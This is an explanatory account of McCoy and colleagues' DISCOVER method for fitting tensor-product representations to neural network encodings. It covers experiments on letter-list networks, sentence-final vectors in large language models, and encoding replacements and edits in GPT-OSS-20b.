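McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters. Let A, B and C have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For CA, the products are 3 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1), which add up to (3, 1). For AC the sum is (1, 3), so the order is no longer lost. Now suppose that W and b turn each sum (x, y) into (x + 2y + 4, y − x):

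| Letters | Sum of products | After W and b |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 1) | (7, 0) |
| AB | (1, 2) | (9, 1) |
| AC | (1, 3) | (11, 2) |
| CA | (3, 1) | (9, −2) |
| CB | (3, 2) | (11, −1) |

The letters are hard to recognise in the last column, but the encoding is still regular. Moving the second letter one step along the alphabet always adds (2, 1), whatever the first letter is, and moving the first letter one step always adds (1, −1). A later layer can therefore recover both letters from (p, q). The second letter is (p + q − 4)/3, and the first is that value minus q.

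Two networks that used these two encodings could contain entirely different numbers, yet the same equation would fit both, with different values of W and b. Under this equation, encodings therefore count as equivalent if they differ only by stretching, rotating, shifting or reordering. Michaud and colleagues treated the linear states of recurrent networks in much the same way. W also allows the products and the network's encoding to differ in size, so the products may contain 400 numbers and the encoding only 64.

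### The DISCOVER procedure

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (2019), an earlier paper by McCoy and others, introduced the method under another name and applied it to recurrent networks. The method needs a network with an encoder that produces the encoding and a decoder that turns it into an output.

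1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a set of roles, such as "first", "second" and so on.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's encodings are as close as possible to the network's, measured by the mean squared error.
4. Feed the equation's encodings of new inputs to the original decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The last step gives the approximation accuracy, which compares the output with the right answer rather than the network's own answer. This makes no difference for a network that is always right, but it matters for the language models below.

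### Lists of letters

The first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each task in each of four architectures: multi-layer perceptrons (plain layered networks), recurrent networks, transformers and "bottleneck" transformers. The decoder of a bottleneck transformer receives only the encoding at the first letter, so that encoding has to hold the whole list. All the networks performed their tasks nearly perfectly.

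They fitted the equation with five different sets of roles:

| Roles | Role of M in the list QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Third from last | 6 |
| Two-directional | One letter before it, two after | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

With two-directional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture. The lowest average was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists. The bag of words, a control that ignores order, did poorly in every combination.

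The 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 two-directional ones in every case, even though more roles mean more adjustable numbers, which can by themselves improve the fit. Neighbours don't always determine the list, since AAABAA and AABAAA contain the same letters between the same neighbours, but such lists are rare when letters are random. Comparing the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes is cleaner because they have the same number of roles and both determine the list. Left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better, and right-to-left roles the reversing ones. Neither scheme was good enough for most interleaving networks.

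The ordinary transformers provide the weakest evidence here. They produce one encoding per letter, and McCoy and colleagues fitted each encoding with a single filler–role pair, so there was nothing to add up. The other three architectures encode the whole list in one vector of 64 numbers, so for them the equation's sum is an assumption that could have failed.

The bag of words fitted reasonably well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order. The best scores were lower than before, with no set of roles getting above 0.871 for transformers or 0.935 for recurrent networks. Those networks may use roles that nobody tried, or their encodings may follow the equation only roughly.

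### What a full stop encodes

Large language models produce a vector for every token in every layer, rather than a single encoding of a sentence. They process tokens from left to right, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore examined the vectors of full stops in seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, at five depths from the first layer to the last.

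These models have no decoder that reconstructs a sentence from the encoding of its full stop, so McCoy and colleagues trained one for each layer and type of text. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", without error. Their accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for longer sentences with varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

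They then fed these decoders the equation's encodings. For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy. For the lists, 12 two-directional roles did about as well as the network's own encodings, and much better than a scheme with 301 roles that identified each noun by the noun before it.

For the longer sentences, two-directional roles clearly beat roles based on grammar, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stops seem to encode mainly word order.

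Oddly, the decoders often did better on the longer sentences with the equation's encodings than with the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the equation's, so the two must lead to different outputs on at least a quarter of the sentences. McCoy and colleagues think the equation gives a clean version of a structure that is noisy in the real vectors. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks come close to being symbol systems but are not quite symbol systems.

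That may be right, but the equation also has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the sentence's actual words and can restore details that the language model's vector has lost. Omlin and Giles's automata and Swaroop's idealised waves also outperformed the networks they described. In all three cases, the description is a less reliable guide to the network's mistakes because it scores better than the network.

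### Replacing the encodings in GPT-OSS

A decoder that researchers have trained can reveal what is in a vector, but not whether the language model uses it. For GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues removed this gap by letting the model itself produce the output. They used six tasks from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choose the conclusion that follows from two premises.
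- **Computer code:** give the result of a short Python program that changes a list.
- **Language:** turn a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question.

The experiment replaced the vectors of every token that varied between problems, in all 25 layers, with vectors computed from the equation. It left the instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from these replacements. The equation has a separate term for each number in an arithmetic problem and only adds these terms together, so the model still had to do the calculation itself.

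The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in list x". With these roles, each token's vector was also modeled as containing the earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" is modeled as a sum of five terms, one for each word up to and including "poet". The role in each term combines that word's position with the position of "poet". Average accuracy with these roles was always within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, and the largest gap was in arithmetic.

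As with Omlin and Giles's automata, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar answers. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the logic problems right, so an equally accurate version that used the equation could disagree with it on as many as 48% of them, if the two got different problems wrong.

The equation is also less compact than it looks. The filler vectors have 100 numbers and the role vectors have 50, so each product has 5,000. Each of GPT-OSS's vectors has 2,880 numbers, so W has 14.4 million weights. Every layer has its own W, so each task requires 360 million weights, plus up to 3,771 roles. People can understand the form of the equation, but its weights are as hard to interpret as any other large table of weights.

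### Moving a word by addition and subtraction

Because the equation is a sum, we can replace one element of a list by subtracting its term and adding the new element's term. In the two-letter example, the encoding of CA is (9, −2). Subtracting the term for "A second" and adding the one for "B second" changes it by (2, 1), which gives (11, −1), the encoding of CB. McCoy and colleagues edited the network's real encodings this way, using terms from the fitted equation.

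An edit leaves in place whatever the equation missed, which replacing the whole encoding would discard, so only the edit can test whether the missed part affects the answer. If a network kept a second copy of the old letter in a form the equation doesn't describe, that copy would survive the edit and could bring back the old answer. In the letter networks with a single encoding, the edits almost always worked.

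The edits are also less exposed to the problem that Makelov and colleagues found with DAS, which searches for directions that make swaps succeed. DISCOVER fits the equation only to the encodings and does not optimize for successful edits. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, using the equation to move from x = 1 to x = 5 would change H₁ and H₃, as a real change of input does, and leave the unused unit H₂ at zero.

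Edits to GPT-OSS involved many vectors at once, since each word should leave a trace in every later token. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials of each, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which Python function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
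| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |

Nearly all of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have done noticeably worse.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only a word's own vectors, leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but accuracy fell substantially for moving one. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors but spread information about structure over many tokens.

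An edit that moves an adjective could succeed by changing only the word's position, without using grammar. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits that move a word equally far. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place makes it describe the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object into the phrase that follows. If only word order mattered, either edit would work on either sentence.

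The edits worked at least 94% of the time on the right kind of sentence. In the comparisons with prepositional phrases, they worked at most 7% of the time on the wrong kind. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where one mismatched edit still worked 61% of the time. So these encodings depend on grammar, but word order may account for part of the success with relative clauses.

### Combinations left out of the fit

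The results so far don't establish that a network combines fillers with roles in a regular way. It might have unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and add up the vectors for the pairs in its input. The equation can fit such a network too. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the products for different pairs can be linearly independent, and W can then map each one to any vector. The noun lists met this condition, with 300 nouns represented by vectors of 300 numbers and 12 roles by vectors of 100. The fit therefore tested only whether the encoding is a sum of one vector per pair.

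McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem with networks they had built to assign an unrelated random vector to each pair. DISCOVER fitted these networks well, but when they left some pairs out of the fit, it failed completely on lists containing those pairs. It handled left-out pairs well when the network's encoder was an actual tensor product representation.

They then ran the same test on the trained networks. For the letter networks, for example, no list used in the fit had A in first place. The baseline was guessing, which puts the new letters in the right places 1 time in 2 for two letters and 1 time in 6 for three. To discourage separate vectors for each pair, they added a penalty that pushes the equation to use fewer dimensions. For the full stops, in tests of three models on inputs with five new pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it.

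With the penalty, most networks did far better than guessing. The exceptions were the ordinary transformers trained to interleave letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. These figures for GPT-OSS come from problems with two new pairs, which McCoy and colleagues used to choose the strength of the penalty:

| Task | Without the penalty | With the best setting |
|---|---|---|
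| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Computer code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive, present tense and question | 100% | 100% |

The 43% for arithmetic is below the 50% expected from guessing, even though swapping two factors doesn't change their product, which should make guessing easier. The equation did fit arithmetic well when the data used to fit it included all the pairs. So there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS encodes a number and its position in separable parts for this task.

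### When the description is richer than the network

McCoy and colleagues point out that if the decoder performs well with the equation's encodings, those encodings contain the information required for decoding, but the network's own encodings may contain less. Suppose a network encodes only that a letter is first, while the two-directional scheme has separate roles for "first of three" and "first of four". The fit can give both roles the same vector and match the network perfectly, although the network doesn't distinguish between them. So a score of 100% with 21 roles doesn't show that a network encodes positions from both ends of the list.

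Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps had too much freedom. Here the map W is only linear, and the excess freedom is in the description. The remedy would be to merge or remove roles until accuracy drops. McCoy and colleagues don't do this, because they want to show that some tensor product representation fits, not to find out which. Their results do include a partial test. In the recurrent networks that reverse lists, six right-to-left roles did nearly as well as the full 21, so those networks may need few of the extra distinctions.

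The question is less settled for GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues gave all 25 layers the same roles, although they think different layers probably encode different things. Replacing a word requires almost no editing of its traces in later tokens, so some terms in the equation may also have little effect on the answer.

The experimenter also has to supply the roles. This is easy for lists and Python programs, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could perform every task they studied. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of roles. Soulos and others showed in 2020 that a version of the method can learn the roles itself, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to study how networks encode structure separately from which structure they encode.

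The equation describes a network's encoding, not how the network produces it. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to studying the structure of a finished feather rather than how feathers grow, and they don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. A recurrent network builds its encoding one letter at a time, and a multi-layer perceptron processes the whole list at once, yet the same form of equation fits both. The equation therefore groups networks by the form of their encodings, a looser standard than requiring them to run the same algorithm.

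This limits what the equation can predict about new inputs. The combinations in the last experiment were new to the equation, but the network had been trained on them. Networks often fail on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular encodings only for the combinations in its training data. The equation would still produce an encoding for "hedgehog" as an object, and the decoder might handle it correctly, but the network's own encoding could be quite different.
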